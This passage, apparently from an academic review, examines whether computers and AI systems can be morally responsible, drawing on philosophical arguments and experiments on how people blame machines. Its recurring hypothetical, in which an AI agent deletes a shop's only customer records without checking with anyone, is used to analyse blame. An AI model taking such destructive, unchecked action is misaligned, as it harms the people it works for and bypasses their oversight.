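The knowledge condition is the weakest part of the argument. The lift's manufacturer could not have known that this executive would wait that day, but could have known that somebody would sometimes wait a long time. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not help in deciding who is responsible. Yet we blame drunk drivers who had no idea whom they would hit. Matthias also imagines a version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. Although the manufacturer may not have foreseen the galloping, it could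 have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait in a family home might hurt someone, and it could have limited the robot's speed.

Matthias concedes that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but it may be the main one for the child's parents. If people can be to blame for taking a risk, a responsibility gap remains only when a learning machine does harm even though everyone took reasonable care. Such cases resemble the sandstorm on Mars, but may be much more common.

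Investigators can also fail to find a culprit because too many people were partly at fault, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three of their deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and overconfidence in the software, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person. The problem can arise even when the machine does not learn, and several people still bear some responsibility.

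By 2023, Matthias was stressing the power of the companies involved, and the Irish Times reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. But a company escaping responsibility because it is powerful is a different problem from nobody being responsible for a harm.

### Intentions from designers and users

On Deborah Johnson's account, people do not lose responsibility for a program just because they cannot predict it. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers are "moral entities" but not moral agents. She takes five conditions from the philosophy of action:

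1. An agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an *intending to act*.
2. The agent does something outwardly, for example by moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on something that it can help or harm.

A computer that switches off a patient's life support meets the last four conditions. Johnson thinks it fails the first because it has no mental states. She adds that even if its internal states counted as mental, it would lack an intending to act, which comes from an agent's freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach. Only John shoots her, because only he formed an intending to act, although both were free to form one.

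Some neural networks do not behave in a fully determined way. Johnson argues that we cannot know whether this indeterminacy resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally, and she admits that human freedom is itself somewhat mysterious. Yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents by themselves. If we don't know whether they could be free in the relevant way, we should leave that question open. And if a choice can be both free and the product of a mechanism, as Dennett thinks, Johnson also needs to explain why the mechanism has to be a brain.

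Johnson has a better argument about where a computer's purposes come from. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something or directed at it. In her view, computers have intentionality because designers build them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and users then set them to work. A landmine that kills a child years after a war does so without anyone's help at the time, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who buried it intended to kill that child. Their intentions still explain why it was there and why it exploded.

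Johnson extends this to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better ways of getting in. Eventually neither its designer nor its user may know exactly how it works. She denies that this changes anything, because "even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn". In her view, they are taking a risk if they release a program without knowing what it will do, so a designer's ignorance is a reason to be careful rather than the excuse Matthias takes it to be.

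Johnson argues that a program's design makes some actions easier and so more likely, which means the program is not a neutral tool. She wants people to evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. The mock juror who faulted an AI system for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" could say, in Johnson's terms, that a program that deletes without asking is a bad program, and that those who built it that way or deployed it may be to blame.

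Still, the argument from design depends on the earlier argument from freedom. Evolution, parents and teachers shape how a child learns, yet we do not put all the blame for the adult's crimes on them. Johnson can say that the adult has become free and the program has not, but she had difficulty establishing this.

### Blame as a way to get results

Bernd Carsten Stahl agreed that computers fail the usual tests but questioned why this should matter. In *Responsible computers?* (2006), he described responsibility as something people ascribe to one another for a social purpose, mainly to improve behaviour through rewards and punishments. On this view, rationality and emotion matter because deterrence depends on them. A threat will not deter someone who cannot work out the consequences of an action or does not fear them.

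This seems to count against blaming computers, which Stahl says cannot be punished because they lack fear. He also accepts that even if it would be useful for computers to be responsible, it doesn't follow that they are. So he introduces a weaker notion, *quasi-responsibility*. Holding a computer quasi-responsible means linking it to an outcome in order to attach sanctions, without asking whether it is a person or an agent.

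His example is the planning software of a multinational corporation. Such a system may contain centuries of human work, and people can lose their jobs because of its decisions, but people can rarely trace a decision to an individual. If people blamed the system itself, they might stop using it, or a court might "sentence it to death" by banning it. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, suggests that quasi-responsibility might be one way to handle the responsibility gap.

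Stahl admits that the sanctions eventually fall on people, such as shareholders, managers and developers. If a ban on the software works, it is because the company that sells it loses money and builds the next version more carefully. But regulators can already ban a dangerous drug without holding the drug quasi-responsible. Stahl answers that it is often unclear which people to hold responsible, and that blaming the system allows something to be done in the meantime. This is a fair point about complicated organisations, but it supports product bans and recalls as much as it supports a new kind of responsibility.

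He also insists that quasi-responsibility should not excuse the humans involved. This is essential to his theory, in which ascribing responsibility is good only if the effects are good. If employees who blame the planning software stop asking who bought it, blaming the software defeats its purpose. Psychologists would have to find out whether employees would stop asking.

### Judging by appearances

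Coeckelbergh argues that moral responsibility should be ascribed according to how an agent appears to the people who deal with it. On the standard view, a responsible agent must act freely, know what it is doing and be conscious. He objects that we cannot look into other people's minds to check any of this, so in ordinary life, and even in court, we judge from how people behave and how they seem to us. He infers that we may do the same with machines, and that we are justified in ascribing "virtual" moral agency and "virtual" responsibility to a robot to the extent that it appears to have the capacities of a moral agent.

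Virtual responsibility brings only virtual blame and punishment. For instance, an engineer might build a robot that looks unhappy when scolded. Coeckelbergh doubts this would do much good and suspects it might make society less humane. He also thought that no robot or pet in 2009 appeared to be a moral agent, so people should keep blaming users and designers. A chatbot that apologises for its mistake and explains why the mistake was wrong comes much closer to appearing to be a moral agent.

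Coeckelbergh's premise that appearances are our only evidence of other minds is plausible, and Turing made a similar point when he wrote of the polite convention that everyone thinks. But it does not follow that appearances are all we care about. Suppose a driver swerves into a cyclist, apparently on purpose, and doctors later find that he was having a seizure. We withdraw the blame because we were wrong about what happened, and we think we would have been wrong even if nobody had discovered the seizure. Coeckelbergh allows that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, and it is hard to see what could make them so except the facts about the people involved.

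Machines raise a further difficulty because their manufacturers choose how they look and sound. Coeckelbergh himself says that designers can give a robot whatever mask they like. If appearance is enough to justify even virtual blame, a company could make its product a suitable target for that blame by designing it to sound sorry.

### Reasons of the computer's own

In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Thomas Powers (2013) wants to return to what happens inside the machine. He says other philosophers had relied on two considerations, that computers act in more and more important areas, such as medicine, finance and war, and that their abilities increasingly resemble human ones, such as autonomy and sensitivity to values. He thinks neither settles whether a computer is a moral agent, because it might do important work without acting for reasons, and it might be a moral agent without being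 much like a human.

For Powers, a moral agent is something that acts for its own reasons and thereby helps or harms a being whose welfare matters morally. A computer must therefore have states that represent the world and cause its behaviour. Powers rejects the idea that it is enough for us to adopt Dennett's intentional stance towards it. Suppose a computer kills a man called Jones. It contains one state representing Jones's position, another representing that Jones is to be killed, and a command to use lethal force. Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these states caused the killing in the normal running of the program, but not if Jones died because an electrical surge flipped some switches.

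An obvious objection is that programmers put the states there. Powers therefore distinguishes external intentional states, such as a warning on a screen, which mean something to people, from internal ones, which mean something to the computer. A shovel handle also has external intentionality, because its designer shaped it for the human hand. Searle had argued that a computer can have no meanings of its own, but Powers says he can think of no possible evidence that its internal states mean nothing to it. We cannot inspect other people's reasons directly either. A brain scan might show what was happening in someone's neurons, but it would not show the beliefs and plans the person acted on.

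This establishes less than Powers needs, because a lack of evidence that a computer's states mean nothing to it is not evidence that they mean something to it. He also holds that intentional states do not require consciousness, and offers as proof that a book can contain them without being conscious. But by his own distinction, the meaning in a book is external, so the example does not show that something unconscious could have reasons of its own.

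Powers's definition of a moral agent also seems too generous. A toddler who bites a brother to get a toy back acts for a reason and does harm, yet Powers says small children are not moral agents because they lack the rational capacity for full agency. If so, a computer also needs that capacity, not just states that cause harm.

Powers had written with Johnson in 2005 and 2008, and both started from much the same theory of action. They reached opposite conclusions because Johnson requires that an agent's intending to act come from freedom, while Powers thinks that humans are "all machine" and so have nothing necessary for moral agency that a computer must lack. In his view, computers could become moral agents without being moral patients, so we could fault a computer for what it did to us without having to worry about how we treated it.

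### Feelings, companies and language models

Many philosophers think that a theory of moral agency that doesn't require consciousness leaves out the point of blame. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* defends the view that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Carissa Véliz made a related argument in *Moral zombies* (2021). In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz compares algorithms to zombies that behave as moral agents do. She argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain, and that something that feels nothing cannot value anything. She concludes that such a thing cannot act for moral reasons, even if it follows a list of values perfectly.

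If Véliz is right, seeing a machine as a good planner gives no reason to blame it, because it lacks experience. But her claim about understanding may be too strong, since people born unable to feel physical pain can still know that it is wrong to burn someone. She could answer that these people have suffered in other ways. The question would then be whether a being that had never suffered at all could understand why suffering matters.

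Companies are a difficult case for the view that responsibility requires feeling. We blame an oil company for a spill, although few people think the company feels anything. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, could be responsible moral agents under certain conditions, which include being able to make moral judgments and act on them. A defender of Véliz can reply that a company reaches its decisions through people who can feel shame, so its moral understanding may come from them. An AI system that runs without supervision has no such members. List's parallel therefore shows that a responsible agent need not be a single conscious individual, but leaves open whether an agent with no conscious members could be responsible.

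Jen Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz co-supervised, disagrees with her about consciousness. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent without being conscious, but that existing ones, including large language models, are not moral agents. Semler considers two theories of mental states, one close to Dennett's and one that requires the right kind of internal representations, and concludes that existing systems lack mental states on both and so cannot act intentionally. Semler also argues that these systems lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons as a moral agent must.

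This verdict applies to the systems that existed by January 2025 and depends on what they could do, so philosophers have to re-examine it as models improve. Better reasoning alone, however, would not answer Véliz's argument.

Semler also separates agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for them. Floridi and Sanders drew a similar line, but Semler requires even the first kind of agent to have mental states. An employee who used this distinction could, without contradiction, say that a future AI agent had acted wrongly by deleting a shop's records and decline to blame it.

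## The first tests on people and the theory of mind perception, 1995 to 2014

People who say that something is the computer's fault may really believe the computer is a moral agent, or they may only be speaking figuratively. To find out which, Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 computer science students at a Californian university for 90 minutes each. All were men, because few women were taking the subject. The students knew better than most people how programs work, so one might expect them to be unusually reluctant to blame a program.

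The students judged two cases. In one, a computer that administers radiation treatment mistakenly gives a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, a computer that assesses job seekers wrongly rejects a qualified worker. The interviewers also varied how much people were involved. In some versions, the computer ran entirely by itself. In others, it was operated by a person with little authority or expertise, such as a hospital orderly, or overseen by an expert, such as the patient's doctor.

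Of the 29 students, 79% thought that computers make decisions and 45% thought that they have intentions. While 83% (about 24 students) attributed at least one of the two to computers, only about 21% (about six students) consistently blamed the computer for the errors. At least 18 students therefore attributed decisions or intentions to computers without consistently blaming them.

Some of these students meant very little by "decision". Nearly all the students, whether or not they thought that computers make decisions, justified their answer by saying that computers follow rules and lack free will. One said that a computer was "deciding based on a clear strict algorithm", and counted this as a decision. Another said that a computer's decisions were ones that "somebody else has made before and programmed into the computer", and did not count them. They disagreed only about whether to call what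 computers do deciding, not about how computers work. Every student who thought that computers make decisions also thought that these differ from human decisions. The students who attributed intentions to computers could not explain why, even when the interviewers pressed them.

The students also gave different reasons for blaming computers and for blaming people. When they blamed a person, such as the system's designer, 80% of their reasons concerned the person's failure to do what one could reasonably expect, for example through negligence. When they blamed the computer, 96% of their reasons concerned its part in the events that led to the harm. Most of the blame they placed on the computer therefore looks more like causal than moral responsibility.

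The students who did not blame the computer almost always said that it lacked something it would need to be blameworthy, and they never excused a person for that reason. So they did connect blame with having a mind, but they did not take a computer's decisions as evidence of the right sort of mind. The interviews are good evidence that people can say a machine decides without blaming it. They cannot show what people would do if they believed a machine decides as a person does, because hardly any of these students believed that.

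### Politeness without belief

The communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University found a different kind of gap between what people believe about computers and how they treat them. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) reported that even people who knew a lot about computers applied social rules when judging them. People give more weight to praise from a third party than to self-praise, and they made the same distinction between a computer that praised another computer and one that praised itself.

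The best-known experiment in this series, by Nass, Moon and Carney, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer tutored people on a topic, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some people rated its performance on the same computer, and others used a different computer or pen and paper. Those who used the same computer gave it better ratings, just as people answer more kindly when a teacher asks how the lesson went than when a stranger asks about the teacher. According to *Treating things like people*, everyone in that group denied trying to spare the computer's feelings.

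Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, used a few simple cues to make computers seem dominant or submissive. In an experiment with 48 people, they found that participants responded to the computers as they would to people with similar personalities.

In 1992 Nass called such behaviour anthropomorphism, but in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) he and Moon argued that anthropomorphism, in the sense of sincerely believing that computers have human characteristics, could not explain the results. They thought people were so practised at being polite and returning favours that they did both with computers without thinking.

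If blame works in the same way, people could blame a machine out of habit without believing that it has a mind. The experiments do not show that blame works this way, because rating a computer a little too kindly takes less thought than accusing it of a wrong. The participants' denials are not conclusive either, because someone who half believed that the computer would mind a bad rating might be embarrassed to tell a researcher.

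### The robot that withheld a prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had a robot treat people unfairly in person, whereas the hospital and employment computers that Friedman and Millett asked students about had done nothing to those students. Forty students each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. It offered to shake hands, said it was interested in bonsai trees and tried to make a joke. The students did not know that a person in another room was controlling its speech and movements from a script.

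Robovie then kept score in a scavenger hunt in which students could win $20 by spotting seven items within two minutes. The researchers had made the game so easy that everyone would find enough items, but Robovie always announced that the student had found only five. If a student objected, it stuck to its score, with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that" (Ackerman, *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*). Most students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*.

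Afterwards, an interviewer spent 50 minutes asking each student about Robovie's mind, social qualities and accountability for the lost prize. For comparison, the students also considered a human who did the same thing and a vending machine that failed to give change. About 65% held Robovie at least partly accountable. On average, the students held it less accountable than the human but more accountable than the vending machine.

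Ackerman also reports what the students said about Robovie's mind:

| Judgment about Robovie | Share of the 40 students |
|---|---|
| It can think | about 75% |
| It is at least partly accountable | 65% |
| It is conscious | 50% |
| It has emotions | about 30% |

These percentages do not show how each student combined the answers, but they do set some minimums. About 26 students held Robovie accountable, while 20 thought it was conscious and about 12 thought it had emotions. So at least six students held it accountable without thinking it was conscious, and at least 14 or so without thinking it had emotions. Véliz would say these students were mistaken, since she argues that something without feelings cannot act for moral reasons. Students' answers about accountability may have matched their answers about thought more closely. All 26 who held Robovie accountable may have been among the 30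 or so who said it could think, though at least four of those 30 did not hold it accountable.

The students' own words, collected in *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013), are often more sceptical than the percentages. One student said that Robovie could be "programmed to act upset, but he's not like really upset". Another said of a computer, "I don't think it thinks. I think it loads programs", then added that Robovie thinks like a computer. So a "yes" when students were asked if Robovie can think may mean as little as a "yes" did in 1995 when people were asked if computers decide.

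The answers about forgiveness are also hard to interpret. Live Science reports that 78% of the students, or about 31, would forgive Robovie if it upset them. At least five of these students did not hold the robot accountable at all for the lost prize. One student compared forgiving Robovie to forgiving a dog that has covered the furniture in mud, because people can tell themselves that it is only a dog, or only a robot. In Strawson's terms, this is closer to the objective attitude than to forgiveness, because the student is deciding that resentment was never appropriate rather than giving up a justified resentment.

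The difference between this 65% and the 21% from 1995 doesn't show that people had become readier to blame machines, because the studies counted different things. Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who held Robovie accountable to any degree, whereas Friedman and Millett counted students who consistently blamed the computer. Robovie also had a body and a voice, and it had just cost the student $20. A human was running it, so it spoke more fluently than a robot of the time could have done by itself. The interviewers asked the students whether they thought someone was controlling it, and a student who suspected this may have been blaming that person instead.

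The researchers nevertheless argued that the laws of armed conflict should take account of the moral accountability of robots that hurt humans, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). Their results give some reason to expect that survivors of an attack would blame a humanoid robot that took part in it, but no reason to think that the survivors would be right.

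### Which part of a mind goes with punishment

A larger study had already suggested why people might hold a robot accountable without thinking it has emotions. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 online surveys completed by 2,040 people. The surveys compared 13 characters. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet, which communicated through gaze, facial expressions and babbling.

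Respondents to each survey answered the same question about each of the 78 possible pairs of characters. For example, they might judge whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain, on a scale from "much more" for one character, through "both equally", to "much more" for the other. Eighteen surveys concerned mental capacities, such as pain, memory and planning, and another six concerned personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

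The researchers averaged each character's scores for each capacity, then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. Characters who scored high for hunger also tended to score high for fear and pain, for instance, so these capacities belong in one group. Two groups accounted for nearly all the differences between the characters. One, which the researchers called experience, contained 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy. The other, which they called agency and this report calls mental agency, contained self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. People do not always attribute the two together. The participants saw God, for example, as having a great deal of agency but little experience.

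One of the surveys on personal judgments asked respondents to suppose that both characters had caused someone's death, and to choose which more deserved punishment. The answers correlated at 0.82 with agency but only 0.22 with experience. Another survey asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated at only 0.26 with agency but 0.85 with experience. Gray and colleagues concluded that people link agency with moral agency and experience with moral patiency. If this is right, people could think that a machine that seems to plan but not to feel deserves punishment, and still not mind hurting it.

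The correlation of 0.82 is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the seven capacities in the agency group was morality. Gray and colleagues defined it for respondents as being able to tell right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, which is close to a definition of moral agency. Morality was also among the capacities most strongly tied to the group. The agency score therefore partly measured how far people saw a character as a moral agent, so we would expect some correlation with deserving punishment.

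The correlation also compares characters, not the people who rated them, so the study cannot show that people who see more agency in Kismet are also more willing to punish it. Kismet was the only machine among the 13 characters, and comparisons between the others could produce a high correlation even if nobody had a settled opinion about robots. For example, a baby plans less well than an accountant and deserves less punishment for causing a death.

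In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) called it premature to divide mental capacities into two groups, experience and agency. They thought this division might reflect how people distinguish one sort of being from another rather than how they understand mental life itself. In four studies, they found three groups, body, heart and mind, each containing some aspects of experience and some of agency. If their division is better, a single score for agency may combine capacities that matter for blame with others that do not.

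### The path to blame

None of this explains how a person gets from seeing a mind to blaming it. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) tried to set out the steps. They first distinguished blame from anger and from the judgment that an action is wrong. People can feel angry at bad weather, or at another person without knowing why, and they often judge an action wrong without giving a reason. Blame is always directed at someone, and it requires what they call warrant, meaning that the person who blames must be able to give grounds. They point out that it would be socially unacceptable to say that someone deserves blame but that one can't say why.

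They call their account the path model, because a person's answer at one step determines what they consider next:

1. The person notices that an event has violated a norm.
2. The person decides whether an agent caused the event. If none did, the person may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
3. If an agent did cause it, the person judges whether the agent brought it about intentionally.
4. If the agent acted intentionally, the person considers its reasons. Blame is slight if the reasons justified the action and severe if they did not.
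5. If the agent did not act intentionally, the person considers whether it should have prevented the event and whether it could have.

People can go through these steps quickly and unconsciously. Someone who sees a man kick a dog may reach step four in an instant.

Suppose the owner of the furniture shop follows this path after the AI agent has deleted the customer records. The loss violates a norm, and the program caused it. But Malle and colleagues use "agent" to mean people and groups, so the owner must first be willing to treat software as an agent. If so, the owner may think the program deleted the records intentionally, to free up space. That would be a fairly good reason, since an employee had told it to free up space. Or the owner may think the program meant to free up space but destroyed the only copy of the records by accident. The owner then has to ask whether it should have looked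 for a backup and whether it could have. The mock juror who faulted an AI system for deleting data without checking with anyone made this last kind of judgment.

In this model, a perceived mind matters because intentions, reasons and the ability to foresee an outcome all belong to a mind, specifically to its agency. No step depends on whether the agent can feel anything. This fits the low correlation between experience and deserving punishment, and the finding that students held Robovie accountable without attributing emotions to it.

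The model also implies that people who see more of a mind in a machine could blame it less. They can credit it with good reasons only if they think it has reasons at all, and a program that seems to understand its instructions may also seem to have had a sensible purpose.

Most of the students who blamed the computer in 1995 gave only causal grounds, which Malle and colleagues would not consider enough for blame. The students may have been using the word "blame" loosely, or people may accept weaker grounds for blaming a machine. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the path model, gives some reason to expect people to accept weaker grounds for machines. According to this account, communities demand evidence for blame because blaming can harm the critic, the person blamed and the community. Somebody who unfairly blames a printer risks much less than somebody who unfairly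 blames a colleague, so other people have less reason to ask for evidence.

Psychologists disagree about whether people judge minds first and blame afterwards. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argued that people immediately react favourably or unfavourably to a harmful event, and that an unfavourable reaction encourages them to interpret the evidence in ways that support blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, call such accounts "blame-early" and contrast them with "blame-late" accounts, in which people infer mental states before they blame. On a blame-late account, the shop's owner blames the program after concluding that it knew what it was doing, whereas on a blame-early account, fury at the program leads the owner to conclude that it must have known. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests that the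 influence may run in both directions, perhaps repeatedly, as a person thinks the matter over.

### Seeing a mind because of the harm

In 2013 experiments by Adrian Ward and colleagues, people attributed more mental capacities to robots and corpses if these were harmed, according to PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm*. The capacities included self-control and planning as well as hunger and emotions, so the effect was not limited to experience. Ward's explanation was that people sense that something wrong is happening and infer that "someone must be there to receive that wrong". The last experiment suggested that the effect depends on how much of a mind the victim seems to have in the first place.

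Because the robot was the victim in these experiments, they do not show that a robot seems to have more of a mind after it has hurt somebody. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) give a theoretical reason to expect that it might. They argue that people understand wrongdoing through a template of two minds, one that intends the harm and one that suffers it. Ladak, Harris and Anthis explain in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities* that this implies people who see only one half of the template will assume the other, so someone who sees a victim will assume there is a culprit.

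The family of the cancer patient who received too much radiation knows that he suffered. If they cannot find a doctor or technician who meant to hurt him or was careless, the computer may be the closest thing they have to a culprit, and they may begin to speak of what it was trying to do. Their belief that the computer has intentions would then result from their search for someone to blame.

This possibility is a serious problem for the Robovie study, because every student gave an opinion of Robovie's mind after it had withheld the prize, and there was no comparison group that it had treated fairly. Being cheated may have led some students to see more of a mind in Robovie and others to see a faulty machine. The problem is smaller for the surveys by Gray, Gray and Wegner, because mostly different people answered the questions about mental capacities and the one about punishment, and the capacity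 questions did not mention a death.

### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley varied how much of a mind a machine seemed to have before anything went wrong. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another used a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained what it was doing. A third used the same self-driving car, but with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice that gave the explanations.

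After a first drive, the participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These questions are mostly about mental agency. Participants rated the plain self-driving car much higher than the ordinary one, and Iris higher still. The difference between Iris and the plain self-driving car was 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which psychologists usually call moderate.

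On the second drive, another car pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers designed the crash to be clearly the other driver's fault and almost impossible to avoid, and only one participant escaped it. They measured trust through questionnaires, changes in heart rate after the crash and ratings of how startled people looked on video. People trusted Iris more than the plain self-driving car on all the measures combined and on the physical reactions alone, but the questionnaires alone showed no reliable difference. People may therefore have been calmer partly because a pleasant voice had been talking to them.

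Participants perceived the least mind in the ordinary car, more in the plain self-driving car, and the most in Iris. But they blamed the plain self-driving car most, Iris 0.44 standard deviations less, and the ordinary car least. Waytz and colleagues had predicted that people would blame Iris less than the plain self-driving car, because a car that seems to think also seems more competent, and people tend to assume that a competent driver hit by another driver did nothing wrong. Participants liked the two self-driving cars about equally, so greater liking for Iris probably does not explain the difference in blame.

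The path model is consistent with both changes. An ordinary car is not an agent, so people don't ask what it should have done. A car that steers itself might have swerved, so a passenger can wonder whether it should have. If the car also seems attentive and able to anticipate danger, the passenger may assume it would have avoided the crash if it could have.

The measure of blame, however, covered the car's makers as well as the car. Waytz and colleagues averaged six ratings. Three measured how responsible people thought the car, its designers and the company that developed it were for the crash. The other three measured how strongly people felt that the car should be destroyed and that its engineer and the company should be punished if a similar crash happened in the real world. A lower average might mean that people blamed Iris less, blamed her makers less, or both. Separate averages for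 the car and its makers would have distinguished these possibilities.

Waytz and colleagues also could not test a crash that the car itself had caused, and a humanlike machine may attract more blame if it is at fault. In Joo's later experiment, both the humanlike Tay and a nameless program had themselves done wrong, and people faulted Tay more.

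## Whether people mean it literally when they say a robot knew, 2017 to 2023

Someone who says a robot vacuum cleaner knew about the stairs may believe it has knowledge, or may just want a quick way to explain why it turned round. The difference matters for blame, because a figure of speech gives no grounds for it. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a watch that "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed. According to the paper, such phrases are harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time.

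*Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) describes a person who has no opinion on whether a robot has a mind but uses words like "wants" to predict its behavior. Under the paper's analysis, attributing a mental state to a robot means believing that the robot has it, so this person attributes no mental states to the robot. Many people may be in a similar position. The paper quotes Thellman and colleagues, who point out that people might say a robot lawnmower wants to avoid trees but deny that it has a mind, a will or desires.

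To learn what people believe about robots, then, researchers have to do more than count mental words.

### Choosing between two explanations

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, introduced a questionnaire called InStance. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of a humanoid robot, iCub, doing something such as grasping an object or looking at a person. Participants move a slider between a mechanical explanation of the behaviour and a mental one, towards whichever they find more plausible. For instance, one explanation might attribute a turn of the head to the calibration of the robot's motors, and the other to its surprise at what it saw. The slider starts at 50 and runs from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

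The 106 Italian speakers scored an average of 40.73, so they leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. But the averages for single items ranged from 10 to 78, and people tended to push the slider towards one end instead of leaving it near the middle. Of the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 27 had an average above 50.

The mental explanation was more popular in only nine of the 34 items, and eight of those nine showed the robot with one other person. Marchesi and colleagues nevertheless concluded from a statistical analysis that the presence of people did not explain the scores. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the items to 353 French speakers, kept the 12 that worked best and found that these formed two groups. The average score was 50.8 for the group they describe as showing iCub interacting with a human and 30.6 for the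 one they describe as showing it alone. People may find it more natural to explain a robot's actions by its thoughts when it is interacting with someone.

Marchesi and colleagues took an average reliably above zero as evidence of the intentional stance. This is a low standard, because participants could meet it by sometimes stopping the slider short of the mechanical end. The questionnaire also had participants judge which description was more plausible, not whether the robot had a mind, and Marchesi and colleagues accept that people may only treat robots as if they had mental states.

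The slider also puts mental and mechanical explanations at opposite ends. Someone might think that iCub looked at a ball because its program points its cameras at moving things, and also because it wanted the ball. That person has to leave the slider in the middle, where somebody with no opinion would also leave it. If Dennett is right that a mechanical explanation does not displace an explanation by reasons, a person can accept both without being confused.

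The score may also depend more on the person than on the robot. In a small experiment in *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, the average score was 43.8 after people watched a robot behave mechanically and 43.4 after they watched it behave in a humanlike way.

### Explaining what a robot did

In 2017 Thellman and colleagues compared robots with people directly. They showed participants pictures and descriptions of the same behaviour by a person or a humanoid robot, such as "Ellis makes a fantastic cake" or "Ellis burns the cake". Participants rated how intentional the behaviour was and how plausible they found seven kinds of explanation for it. According to Marchesi and colleagues, participants rated the robot and the person very similarly but were less confident in their ratings of the robot.

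De Graaf and Malle (2019) compared how people explained surprising behaviour by humans and robots. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, report that people explained both in terms of beliefs and desires, though they mentioned needs and wants less often for robots. This small difference could matter for blame. In the path model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, people judge an intentional wrong by the agent's reasons, and a robot that had beliefs but wanted nothing would lack the desire that is part of an ordinary reason.

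These studies show that people find it natural to explain a robot's behaviour in mental terms, but not that they believe the explanations. The owner of the lawnmower could give the same explanations without believing them. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* adds that people who read about a robot or look at pictures of it are considering its behaviour in the abstract, not reacting to it.

Stuart and Kneer report that in a study Banks published in 2020, participants did equally well at attributing mental states to robots and humans that behaved in the same way, as measured by standard tests of whether people infer mental states. But when Banks asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. Some of them may have thought that having a mind takes more than having a few beliefs. Others may have been using the language of belief without meaning it literally.

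### The robot that polluted the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people would take back the claim that a robot knew something. They started from what they call the Slippery Slope hypothesis, that people adopt the intentional stance, attributing mental states to a robot to make sense of it, and then come to see it as a moral agent. In the moderate version, this happens automatically, and people would withdraw the mental states if they thought about it. In the strong version, people sincerely believe that the robot has them.

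The 513 American participants each read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company called Shill & Co. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not. Either a dry season leaves the water badly polluted and many people fall seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does.

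Participants rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis "knew" about and "wanted" the groundwater pollution. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk of harm, so the question about knowledge was also the measure of recklessness.

The table gives each factor's effect as a percentage of the variation in ratings that the other factors do not explain. Asterisks mark statistically reliable effects.

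| Judgment | Human, company or robot | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether people fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.1% | 18.9%* | 1.8%* |
| Blame | 3.8%* | 21.9%* | 0.2% |
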